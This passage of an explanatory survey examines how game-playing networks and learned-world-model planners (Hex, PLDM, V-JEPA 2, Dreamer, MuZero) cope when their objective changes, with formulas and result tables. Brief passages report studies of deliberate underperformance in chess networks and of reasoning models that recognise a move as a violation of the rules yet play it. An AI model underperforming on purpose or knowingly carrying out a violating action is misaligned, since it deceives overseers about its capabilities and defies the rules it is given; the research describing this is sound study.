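The closest to a clean test uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Misère Hex has the same board and moves, but the player who connects their edges loses. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network for each game through 20 hours of self-play, then had each network play the other game.

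The Hex network lost all 300 of its games of Misère Hex on the same 11×11 board, and the Misère network lost all 300 of its games of Hex. Both players used a tree search of 800 simulations per move, so the networks had help that a searchless player lacks. The search applied the new winning condition when it reached the end of a game, but everywhere else it relied on values and first guesses the network had learned for the old goal.

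Changing the size of the board did far less damage. A network trained on a 9×9 board won 56% of its games on the 11×11 board against a network trained there, and the 11×11 network won every game on a 13×13 board. The networks trained on larger boards had a disadvantage, because their games took longer and they completed fewer rounds of training in 20 hours. Still, skill at Hex carried over to new boards but was lost when only the goal changed. Horde doesn't separate these two changes.

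Some of what the network had learned was still useful for the new goal. After another 20 hours of training on Misère Hex, the 11×11 Hex network won 98% of its games against the network trained only on Misère Hex, though the Hex network had trained for twice as long in total. A network that started on a 19×19 Hex board won only 3% after the same procedure. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) similarly reports that, for this pair of games, neither the policy nor the value function transfers well directly, but the network's internal features can still help.

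In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan compared seven chess variants using simpler players that choose moves by weighting 11 strategic features. The weights of six features changed sign across the variants, so what helped in one game hurt in another. The other five kept the same sign even though the set included an inverted objective, so reversing every weight would have been wrong. Starting from weights learned under an inverted objective reliably made another variant harder to learn, while starting from those learned on a structurally similar variant helped.

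### Asking a network to play differently

Some chess networks have an input that can make them play worse. Maia-2, for example, predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. *Playing Dumb* (2026) found that when researchers set it to a low rating, its internal activity still represented threats on the board about as well as before, and targeted changes to that activity brought back the stronger moves. But at a low rating Maia-2 imitates weak players who are trying to win, so this setting would not make it good at forcing an opponent to checkmate it.

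In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a searchless network that follows written descriptions of a playing style. A request to castle queenside and attack with pawns raised the share of games with queenside castling from 13% to 94%. These requests change the network's style but not its goal of winning. Badanin also warns that if the network's rating falls when a prompt asks for reckless attacks, the drop can't show whether the network is following the prompt or just playing badly. A test of losing on purpose would have the same problem unless it measured success against an opponent that was also trying not to win.

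A network can be given its goal in text and still learn that goal from its training examples. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) trained small language models on chess moves, with instructions that named checkmate as the goal. It concluded that the models had learned the goal from the moves, not the instructions.

*Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) came closer to changing only the goal. Its examples showed players maximizing their own payoffs in simple games, and its instructions then described a new objective, such as maximizing the difference between the two players' payoffs. The paper described the results as promising when prompts guided the model through searching and evaluating the options. But each game was a single choice from a small table, so the model had little skill to lose when the goal changed.

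In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti ran a harder test on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two reasoning models that newer ones have since overtaken. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up neighboring pieces, which changes the legal moves and the ways a game can end. The test used 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under atomic rules. The models' moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning probability under atomic rules as under standard rules in the same positions.

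The effect was hidden when Co and Konuganti compared positions without this filter, because moves the network learned under the old rules are often acceptable under the new ones. Horde has the same weakness as a test because it rewards captures.

The models made some use of the written rules, since their play collapsed when the prompt left the rules out. More reasoning reduced the gap but didn't close it. Sometimes a model worked out that a move was bad under atomic rules and played it anyway. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, by the same two researchers, compares this to an AI agent that recognizes an action as a violation and carries it out.

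## How is the reward swapped inside a planner with a learned world model?

The Hex networks lost every game of Misère Hex even with search, because the search relied on values learned for the old goal. A planner avoids this problem if its world model predicts only what follows from each action and a separate function scores the predictions. An engineer can then replace the scoring function without changing the world model. In the clearest test of this idea, researchers reversed the sign of a planner's cost function, and an agent built to reach a target evaded the target without retraining.

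Some learned world models include the objective. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a narrow definition of the term in reinforcement learning covers two learned parts, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. To swap the reward, an engineer needs the state predictor to work without the reward predictor.

### Planning with a separate cost function

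In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a planner whose world model contains no reward. Their method, Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM), learns from recordings of states and actions, which don't show what the agent was trying to do or whether it succeeded.

PLDM has two networks. An encoder h turns an image of the current state s into a list of numbers z, called a latent state. A predictor f takes a latent state and an action and estimates the next latent state:

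ẑ₀ = h(s₀), ẑₜ = f(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Training reduces the squared distance between each prediction ẑₜ and the encoding zₜ of the image that actually came next:

L = Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖²

This loss alone has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same numbers and so every prediction is perfect. Sobal and colleagues therefore added terms that keep the latent states varied, and another that trains a small network to infer the action from two successive latent states. None of these terms refers to a goal.

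The goal enters only when the agent acts. Given an image s_g of the goal, the cost of a sequence of H actions is the total distance between the predicted states and the goal:

Cost(a, s₀, s_g) = Σₜ ‖h(s_g) − f(ẑₜ, aₜ)‖, for t from 0 to H − 1

The planner then repeats a short cycle:

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image.
2. It samples many action sequences and uses the predictor to work out where each would lead.
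3. It computes the cost of each sequence and combines the sequences into a plan, giving more weight to those with lower costs.
4. It carries out the start of the plan, observes the new state and plans again.

Engineers call this cycle model predictive control. Frequent replanning limits the damage from prediction errors, because each new plan starts from a real observation.

### From reaching a target to evading it

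Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five methods that learn policies, using 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments. In the simpler environment, a dot moves around two rooms joined by a door. An episode succeeds if the dot gets within 1.4 pixels of a target in the other room in 200 steps or fewer.

The researchers then replaced the target with a pursuer that always took the shortest path to the dot. The dot now had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. They gave PLDM the pursuer's position in place of the goal image and negated the cost, so the planner chose the actions that took the dot farthest from the pursuer. They did not change the encoder or predictor.

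Four of the other methods couldn't attempt this task because they are goal-conditioned policies that accept a state to reach but not a state to avoid. Someone could give such a policy a distant corner as its goal, but choosing a safe corner would itself take planning.

The fifth method, HILP, could attempt the evasion task. It learns a latent space in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them, then trains a policy that moves in any requested direction through that space. Sobal and colleagues reversed the direction to make the agent flee. PLDM evaded the pursuer more successfully than HILP and stayed farther away, although HILP had been better at reaching targets.

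Putting a minus sign on PLDM's cost works, unlike negating the stored values in the two-step example, because the cost contains no assumptions about how the agent will act later. It is the distance between predicted states and a given state, and the predictor takes the actions as inputs. A search with the reversed cost therefore evaluates the later moves of an agent that is trying to escape.

The planner's new objective is a crude version of evasion. Its formula uses one fixed position for the pursuer, so the agent plans as if the pursuer were standing still and responds to its movement only by replanning. To anticipate that movement, the agent would also need a model of how the pursuer moves. Changing the objective is easy only when the world model predicts everything the new objective depends on.

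The experiment also doesn't establish how much skill PLDM kept, because Sobal and colleagues compared it with an agent that stood still, an agent that moved at random and HILP, but not with an agent trained for evasion from the start. The experiment does show that, in a very simple world, a planner can change to the opposite goal at run time and outperform one flexible policy.

### The price of planning

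PLDM was the least successful of the six methods at its original task when the training data were good:

| Method | Success with good data | Success without recordings through the door | Seconds per 200-step episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% | 13.44 |
| HILP | 100% | 100% | about 0.12 |
| Four goal-conditioned policies | 86.0–96.4% | 8.4–26.3% | 0.12–0.16 for the two timed |

Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM gains less from good recordings because it learns only the dynamics, while the other methods also learn how to behave. The distance it minimizes may be another reason. A dot next to the wall can be close to its target in the image but far from the door it must go through. HILP's distance counts steps, so it includes the detour, but PLDM's training loss doesn't require its distance to do the same.

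Planning also made PLDM about 100 times slower than a policy, at about 0.07 seconds per step compared with less than a thousandth of a second. That delay is tolerable for controlling a simulated dot, but it grows with the size of the world model and the number of sequences the planner tries.

PLDM did better when the data were poor or the surroundings changed. It succeeded almost half the time with only a few thousand recorded steps. It could also learn from recordings of an agent moving at random, because random movement still shows what each action does. In the second environment, a set of mazes, Sobal and colleagues trained each method on recordings from a few layouts and tested it on others. PLDM solved new layouts after training on as few as five, while the other methods did worse the more a layout differed from those in the training data. All six methods had solved at least 97% of trials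 when trained and tested on a single maze.

These results concern changes in the maze rather than the objective, but adapting to either depends on keeping the dynamics separate from behavior. A prediction that walls block movement remains correct even after a wall moves and makes a stored route useless.

### Giving a robot a picture of the goal

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) applied the same design to real robots. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it fill in missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The robot videos included failed attempts, and the researchers used no labels for task, reward or success.

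A user states the objective as a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P predicts the latent state after the actions, s is the position of the arm, z encodes the current camera image, and z_g encodes the photograph. It samples actions at random, keeps the best, samples more around those and repeats. The arm carries out one action before the planner starts again. A different photograph gives the robot a different task.

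Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a goal-conditioned policy that they had fine-tuned on data from the same type of robot and that also received goal images. Both systems always moved the arm to a requested position, but they differed when the arm had to handle objects:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo policy |
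|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory, so the individual rates are rough. For example, the planner did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, although the longer task includes a grasp. The two systems also learned from different data, so the gap between them doesn't only reflect the difference between planning and amortization.

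The researchers had to do part of the planning themselves. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. The system worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Without the intermediate photographs, it would have to search much longer action sequences. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and prediction errors accumulate. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

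Planning each action by predicting latent states took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, or nearly five minutes for an 18-step task. A planner built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

### Agents that practice in imagination

An agent can avoid this delay by using the world model only during training. It practices inside the model and stores the results in a policy. The Dreamer family of agents works this way. At run time these agents use amortized policies, so a new reward generally requires a new round of training.

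*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) showed that an agent can learn to pursue a new reward with little further experience of its environment. Its agent, Plan2Explore, first explored a simulated environment without any reward and built a world model. The researchers then supplied a reward function, used it to label the stored experience and trained a reward predictor. A separate agent learned the task entirely inside the world model. It performed competitively with Dreamer, which had the reward while gathering experience, and did better on one hopping task.

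The researchers also tested Plan2Explore on four tasks for a simulated cheetah. A Dreamer agent that had learned only to run forward struggled on the other three, which suggests that a single reward had shaped what its world model learned. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) found that the internal representations of Dreamer 3, a later version, depended mostly on reconstructing observations, a task-independent goal, and much less on predicting rewards.

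Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

1. A transformer learned to predict video of the game from earlier frames and actions. According to an updated version of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it used 2,500 hours of recorded human play without rewards.
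2. The researchers added an input for the task and trained small output networks to predict the players' actions and the rewards.
3. They froze the transformer and let the agent practice in imagined games. This phase updated only the policy and a value function, so that the policy earned more of the predicted reward.

In Dreamer 4, the task can affect the predicted future only through the actions. The part of the network that handles the task can use the representation of the game, but the part that predicts the game can't access the task. If it could, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear whenever the task is to find them, whatever the player does.

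An engineer with a new reward could therefore keep the world model, which takes a lot of training. But the policy and value function were trained for the old reward, so the engineer would need a new reward predictor and another round of imagined practice. This is retargeting by retraining, although the practice is simulated and needs no new experience in the real environment. The task input can change the task at run time, but only to one covered in training.

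The two designs can also work together. Assran and colleagues propose training a policy in imagination to give the planner a good starting point, and Sobal and colleagues suggest distilling the planner into a policy where speed matters.

### World Action Planner

The planners described so far need a formula or a picture for each goal. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) uses a written instruction instead. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, compares the predicted outcomes with the instruction. Most of the experiments used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash for this.

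The system chooses each movement in four stages:

1. The vision-language model proposes a target position for the robot's gripper.
2. A world model generates a video of what would happen if the gripper moved there.
3. The vision-language model checks the video for problems and adjusts the target. If a can is about to hit the rim of a basket, for example, it raises the gripper.
4. The world model generates videos for several nearby targets, and the vision-language model picks the best. The robot carries out that movement, and the cycle starts again.

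If a trained policy exists for a small skill such as grasping, the planner can use it as a component. The planner simulates what the policy would do from each candidate position, then moves the gripper to one where the policy is likely to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on tasks that combined two familiar ones, on familiar tasks with the objects moved, and on new tasks without expert demonstrations. They compared it with π0.5, a leading robot policy trained by imitation, and DREAMSTEER, which uses a world model to choose among actions that such a policy suggests. They also compared it with the same vision-language model acting on its own proposals, without imagined videos or search.

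| System | Combined tasks | Moved objects | New tasks | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10% | 0% |
| DREAMSTEER | 20% | 10.7% | 18% | 5% |
| Vision-language model without search | 42% | 37.7% | 40% | 10% |
| World Action Planner | 72% | 82% | 78% | 65% |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison, because those systems share nearly everything except the imagined videos and the search. These parts added 30 to 55 percentage points. The imitation policies failed in ways that suggest stored behavior. After finishing the first half of a combined task, π0.5 often stopped moving, since no demonstration had shown it how to move from one half to the other. When the researchers moved an object, π0.5 reached for the old location and often picked up whatever was there.

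The real robot's task was to put a can into a basket. The vision-language model first failed all ten attempts with a green can, and the researchers fine-tuned the world model on these failures. The full system then succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the green can and 12 of 20 with a purple can that was not in the fine-tuning data. Imitation policies trained on the same ten recordings unsurprisingly never succeeded, because the recordings contained no successes to imitate. A world model can still learn from a failed attempt how a can hits the basket's rim, and a planner can use this to avoid the rim.

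The fine-tuning trained the world model on a new setting without any reward, so it does not count as training on the new objective. But the new tasks were close to the old ones. Most involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere, and none reversed a goal as the pursuit test did.

The results also depend on the vision-language model's judgment. Zhang and colleagues had it choose among candidate actions twice, once from imagined videos and once from an accurate simulator, and it made the same choice 78% to 90% of the time. This agreement measures whether the world model changes the ranking. The ranking could still be wrong, because the vision-language model can make the same mistake both times. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.4 lowered the average success rate with moved objects only slightly, from 82% to 79%.

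### Why many tasks favor a planner

Zhang and colleagues also proved two theorems about when planning carries over to new tasks better than imitation. They consider a set of tasks with the same states, actions and dynamics but different rewards. Each learner gets K training episodes, which it divides among the tasks in advance. The imitator records an expert's actions but receives no rewards. The planner learns the dynamics through its own exploration, without an expert.

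The first theorem covers a world with S states, A actions and C tasks, in which each episode lasts H steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. It assumes that the planner can compute the reward for any task. A learner's error is the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

- planner, on every task: error at most min{H, √(H⁵S²A / K)}
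- imitator, on average in the worst case: error at least min{H, HSC / K}

The number of tasks, C, appears only in the second bound. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes and 100 tasks. The imitator gets an average of 10 demonstrations per task, while the planner can use all 1,000 episodes for every task, because the dynamics are the same whatever the reward is.

The proof for the imitator uses unrelated tasks. In each state, each task has its own correct action, chosen at random, so a demonstration of one task doesn't help with another. Real tasks are usually related, and a network trained on many of them may transfer some skill between them. The theorem shows that no imitator can avoid the problem in every case, but some may avoid it in practice.

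The planner's advantage also requires many tasks. For a fixed number of tasks, the imitator's bound shrinks as 1/K and the planner's only as 1/√K, so imitation can be better when there are few tasks. To reach an error of ε, the planner's bound requires fewer episodes only when the number of tasks, C, exceeds about H⁴SA / ε. In a small world with 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and an allowed error of 1, this threshold is 5 million tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that robots meet this condition because people can describe an endless list of jobs in a single workspace. But their experiments covered only 15 tasks, so the theorem supports expecting an advantage for the planner but doesn't explain its size.

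The assumption about rewards matters even more. If the planner had to learn each task's reward separately from experience, it would face the same lower bound as the imitator. Even a perfect description of the dynamics would not help the imitator in the worst case. The planner's advantage therefore depends on having a way to score success on new tasks. World Action Planner uses the vision-language model for this, and in PLDM a person writes the cost function.

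### When the policy is more complicated than the reward

The second theorem removes this difference in access to rewards. Neither learner knows the rewards in advance, and the planner has to estimate them from noisy samples. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are linear in a known set of features φ(s, a), and that the expected reward combines these with known features ψ(c) of the task:

expected reward = φ(s, a)ᵀ Θ ψ(c)

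The planner has to learn the dynamics and the matrix Θ, which can differ from step to step. All tasks share both, so the planner's error falls in proportion to 1/√K on every task, including new ones, as long as some way of exploring covers all the features.

The policies in this comparison score each action using the task features and choose the action with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which no such policy is optimal for every task if its scores are polynomials in the task features of degree less than the number of actions. More training data can't fix this, because the limit comes from the form of the scores.

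The construction resembles a choice between two doors with A options behind each. Each task is a point on a circle, and each door's options are spaced evenly around the same circle, with the second door's options halfway between the first's. An option earns more reward the closer it is to the task's point. With four options per door, those behind the first are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and those behind the second are at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. The best option is behind the second door for a task at 50°, the first for a task at 80° and the second again for a task at 130°.

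The best door changes 2A times around the full circle, or eight times in this example. The difference between a policy's scores for the doors must cross zero at every change. If that difference is a polynomial of degree n in the sine and cosine of the task's angle, it can cross zero at most 2n times, so n must be at least A. The planner stores where the options are and how the reward depends on distance, and it finds the nearest option when it receives a task, so it doesn't have to store the pattern of changes.

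This limit is on the polynomial's degree, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a high-degree score might still need few parameters. Neural networks also aren't restricted to low-degree polynomials, so a large enough network could learn the pattern of doors. But it would have to learn every change of door, while a planner can work out each one from the same short description of the dynamics and the reward.

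## How much of a planner is tied to its original objective?

PLDM and World Action Planner keep the objective in one part that a user can replace. The strongest game-playing planners also rely on shortcuts that were tuned or trained for a single goal, winning. When the goal changes, the rules of the game and the search procedure still work, but most of the shortcuts don't.

### Asking Stockfish to keep its pawns

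Suppose someone wants Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, so the score could be the number left at move 40, or at the end of the game if it ends sooner.

Promoting a pawn to a queen is usually a big step toward winning, but under this goal it loses a point. The fastest possible checkmate comes on Black's second move and leaves White with all eight pawns, so White gets a perfect score even though ordinary Stockfish rates the position as the worst possible for White.

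| Part of the program | What it contains | Use for the pawn goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | legal moves and the positions they lead to | full |
| Search procedure | a way to explore and compare continuations | full, but slower without good shortcuts |
| Final score | win, draw or loss | none, but easy to replace with a pawn count |
| Evaluation function | the chance of winning from a position | limited |
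| Rules of thumb for skipping moves | which moves rarely help a player win | unreliable |
| Endgame tables | results of perfect play with few pieces left | none until someone recomputes them |

Search takes much more computation without the shortcuts. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so the next three moves for each side can be played in about 30⁶, or 730 million, ways. Checking them all at 70 million positions a second takes about ten seconds. Stockfish normally looks much further ahead in that time because it skips most continuations.

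An engineer could quickly write a new evaluation function that counts pawns. But a count ignores which pawns are about to be captured, and a function that predicts this well would need its own tuning or training. The old evaluation would still help a little, since a player with more pieces can defend more pawns.

Some shortcuts work for any goal. Once a search finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can skip the other replies to that move, whatever the score measures. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a destination is never longer than the real route, so it can guide a search to any destination. A planner could also create guidance for each new goal by first solving an easier version of the problem, such as the maze without its walls. How much skill a planner keeps when given a new goal therefore depends on how much of its guidance is general in this way.

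### Where the objective enters the search formula

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, uses much the same search. At each position s in the search tree, according to Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, it follows the action

a = argmax_a [ Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) ]

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried action a, and P(s, a) is the policy prior. N(s, a) counts those simulations, and N(s) is the total for all actions. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. The second term favors actions with a high prior and few visits.

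Each simulation that continues n steps beyond an action returns

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ v

where the r's are rewards along the way and v is the value network's estimate for the last position. Q is the average of these results. The old objective therefore enters the formula through the rewards, the value estimate and the prior. Only the visit counts start from zero in each search, and the other terms determine where the visits go.

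In AlphaZero, as in the Misère Hex experiment, a new winning condition takes effect immediately only when a simulation reaches the end of a game. MuZero uses its network's estimate even at the end of a game, so changing the rule for who wins would not change its search at all.

The prior can mislead a search even when the values are right. Suppose an engineer supplies accurate values for a new goal but keeps the old prior. The old favorite move has a prior of 99% and a value of 0.2 under the new goal, while a better move has a prior of 1% and a value of 0.8. Untried moves are given a value of 0. Under the formula, without the rescaling of Q that MuZero adds, the search tries the old favorite about 420 times before it tries the better move once. It uses its remaining simulations on the better move, but in a search of 800 fewer than 400 remain, so a program that plays the most-visited move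 would still play the old favorite. With equal priors, the search would have tried the better move by its second simulation.

A network trained on one game can even be a worse starting point for another than an untrained network. Soemers and colleagues moved networks from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, to ordinary Hex. After 20 hours of further training, many of them lost most of their games to networks that had trained only on Hex. One possible reason is that draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the old value estimates fit Hex poorly.

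### What MuZero's model can leave out

AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game to work out the next position, the legal moves and when the game ends. MuZero, which replaces those rules with a learned model, matched AlphaZero's strength at chess, shogi and Go. Learning the model makes planning possible where nobody can write down the rules, but it also ties the model to the objective.

The model turns recent observations into a hidden state, much like PLDM's latent state. Given a hidden state and an action, it predicts a reward and the next hidden state, and from each hidden state it predicts a policy and a value. Training minimizes

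L = Σₖ [ ℓ_r(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓ_v(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓ_p(πₖ, pₖ) ]

over the current state and the next five steps, along with a small penalty on large weights. The three terms compare the predicted reward r with the observed reward u, the predicted value v with a target z based on later results, and the predicted policy p with the search's visit shares π. No term compares the hidden state with the next board or screen. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the model's transitions have no training target of their own.

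The theory behind this design is value equivalence. For a policy π and a value function V, a one-step prediction is

(T^π V)(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

A model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same result in every state, for every pairing of a policy and a value function from a chosen set. Such a model can be wrong about everything that doesn't affect those results. This saves effort, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats MuZero as proof that a useful model doesn't need to predict pixels.

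Leaving details out of a model can become a problem when the reward changes. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for reaching a door, and there is a vase near its path. If the vase never slows the robot down, a model that ignores the vase is value equivalent for this task. If the new reward is for leaving the vase unbroken, this model can't distinguish a route that breaks the vase from one that doesn't. Value equivalence only required the model to be accurate for the value functions of the original task, and the new reward has different ones.

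In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to reconstruct the game screen from MuZero's hidden states, to see what those states contained. In the game Chaser, the network could recover the exact position of the player's character from the current hidden state but not from the predicted states for later steps. The researchers found this surprising, because a value-equivalent model should keep whatever the task needs. When they also trained MuZero itself to reconstruct the screen, it could predict the character's position several steps ahead.

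### Planning with unfamiliar actions

A new goal usually calls for actions that the old policy rarely took. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts the results of such actions. The tests used 30 agents trained to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 trained to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 trained to play the Atari game Breakout.

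The model's reward predictions were accurate over a step or two but got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's own behavior. He et al. then ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to take it, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner can't find a better policy if its model gives that policy a low score.

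To test planning from scratch, the researchers replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions and the value network's estimates with random continuations inside the model, so the search had to rely on the model itself. This search had some success in Cart Pole but did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

With the prior restored, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior helped by suggesting good actions and by keeping the search among familiar ones, where the model was more accurate. In Cart Pole, the model made smaller prediction errors on sequences explored with the prior than on those explored without it.

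He and colleagues didn't change the reward, so their experiments test only one of the difficulties of retargeting. But they suggest that giving MuZero a new goal poses a dilemma. Keeping the old prior holds the search close to the old behavior, while removing it leads the search to states where the model is unreliable. A planner with exact rules, like AlphaZero, doesn't have this problem, because its predictions are correct for unusual moves too.

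### How much of MuZero's skill is in its search?

If the policy already contains most of an agent's skill, swapping the search's objective leaves most of that skill aimed at the old goal. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured the contribution of search on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scored each version of MuZero from 0, for an untrained policy, to 100, for the full system:

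| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| nowhere (training looked one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| for both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| during training and at run time | 100 |

Search helped mainly during training. An agent that trained with search and then acted without it kept about 90% of the full score. Search at run time made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The Go result is consistent with the large gains chess networks get from search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many of the other tasks may not need much planning.

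Letting trained agents search with a perfect model, the real simulator, didn't add much either. The median gain was only about 2 percentage points. When the search explored every action evenly, without the prior, performance collapsed even with the simulator, because the value function was inaccurate for actions that the policy would rarely choose. The reward was the same throughout, so a value function can fail on unfamiliar actions even when the goal hasn't changed.

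### Giving MuZero new tasks

To see how MuZero handles new goals, Anand and colleagues trained it on either 10 or 45 simulated robot-arm tasks and then tested it on tasks it had never seen. They compared it with a similar agent that learned action values without a model.

| | MuZero, 10 tasks | MuZero, 45 tasks | Model-free agent, 10 tasks | Model-free agent, 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 97.6% | 77.2% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
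| New tasks, no further training | 26.5% | 17.7% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| New tasks after more training | 94.1% | 76.7% | 80.1% | 78.1% |

MuZero did better than the model-free agent on new tasks, but it lost most of its skill until it had more training. The middle row is a harsh test of retargeting because MuZero didn't receive the new reward function and kept planning with the rewards and values it had learned from the old tasks. The result shows how little those learned rewards and values carry over, but it doesn't measure how well the search would do with a correct new reward.

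Training MuZero to reconstruct images barely changed its success on new tasks, although the same technique clearly helped in video games with new levels but similar rewards. Anand and colleagues suggest several explanations: the training data came from behavior suited to the old tasks, the model may have overemphasized the features those tasks needed, and the agent had to discover each new reward by trial and error.

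*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) later addressed the first of these problems. A version of MuZero first explored without any task, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which it recognized by its own prediction errors. It then received task rewards and continued training. This agent learned the new tasks better than model-free agents did, and both its exploration policy and its world model contributed. A policy trained to explore can help with many goals, unlike a prior trained to win, which mostly helps with winning. But the agent still needed further training for each new reward.

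### A reward that can be replaced

Reusing a learned model under a new reward is an old idea. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it to Atkeson and Santamaria, who in 1997 changed the reward partway through a pendulum task and found that an agent with a model adapted much faster. This reuse is difficult with modern agents because the reward is mixed into what the network learns.

In August 2026, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, proposed a way to separate them. Their system extends Dreamer 3. Its world model first predicts a few properties that a person has chosen, such as an agent's coordinates, and then computes the reward from those properties alone:

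p(r | hidden state) = Σ_s p(r | s) · p(s | hidden state)

The model learns p(s | hidden state), where s stands for the chosen properties, and a person writes the reward function, p(r | s). In a grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, the predicted reward is the probability that the agent is in the goal's column times the probability that it is in the goal's row. If these are 90% and 80%, the predicted reward is 0.72. A user can move the goal by changing its coordinates in the reward function.

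Tamassia and colleagues trained the system on four navigation tasks and a version of Sokoban, then moved the goal to the opposite side of the map. Without further training, a tree search inside the learned model succeeded in 75.6% of trials. It succeeded in 69.6% when the model had learned from labels for only some locations, such as room centers. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%.

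The small gap between the learned model and the simulator suggests that most failures came from the search, which had no value function for the new goal. In the largest 3D environment, the fully labeled system solved eight of nine easy trials, one of nine medium trials and none of the hard trials, in which the agent started farthest from the goal.

The researchers then kept the world model and trained a new policy and value function inside it, using the new reward. The fully labeled system adapted to all five tasks almost immediately. Dreamer 3 mostly failed to adapt, even after learning a new reward predictor from relabeled experience. This comparison somewhat favors the new system, because Dreamer 3 had also failed to reliably learn two of the five original tasks.

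The environments are small, and somebody has to choose the properties in advance. A user can ask for more pawns if the number of pawns is one of those properties. Otherwise, the model may still contain that information, but the user has no direct way to write a reward that depends on it.

### What has to be rebuilt

| Planner | How it predicts what follows | What guides its search | What a new objective requires |
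|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | model trained without reward | only the cost function | a new cost function |
| Tamassia and colleagues' system | model with chosen properties that determine the reward | only the reward function | a new reward function, plus a new value function for distant goals |
| AlphaZero | exact rules | values and a prior trained to win | a new winning condition, then new values and a new prior |
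| MuZero | model trained on rewards, values and policies | values and a prior trained on the same reward | new rewards, values and prior, and possibly a new model |

The more of a planner's parts were trained on the original reward, the less of its skill carries over to a new goal. Those parts also supply much of its strength, so replacing only the score it maximizes tends to leave a planner that pursues the new goal but can't look far enough ahead to pursue it well.

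A planner can rebuild some of these parts by itself. Given exact rules and a new winning condition, AlphaZero could repeat its self-play training to learn new values and a new prior without outside data, though this would take a lot of computation. MuZero would also need experience that shows what the new objective depends on, because its old model may have discarded that information.

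## Can a policy be trained to accept goals it has not seen?

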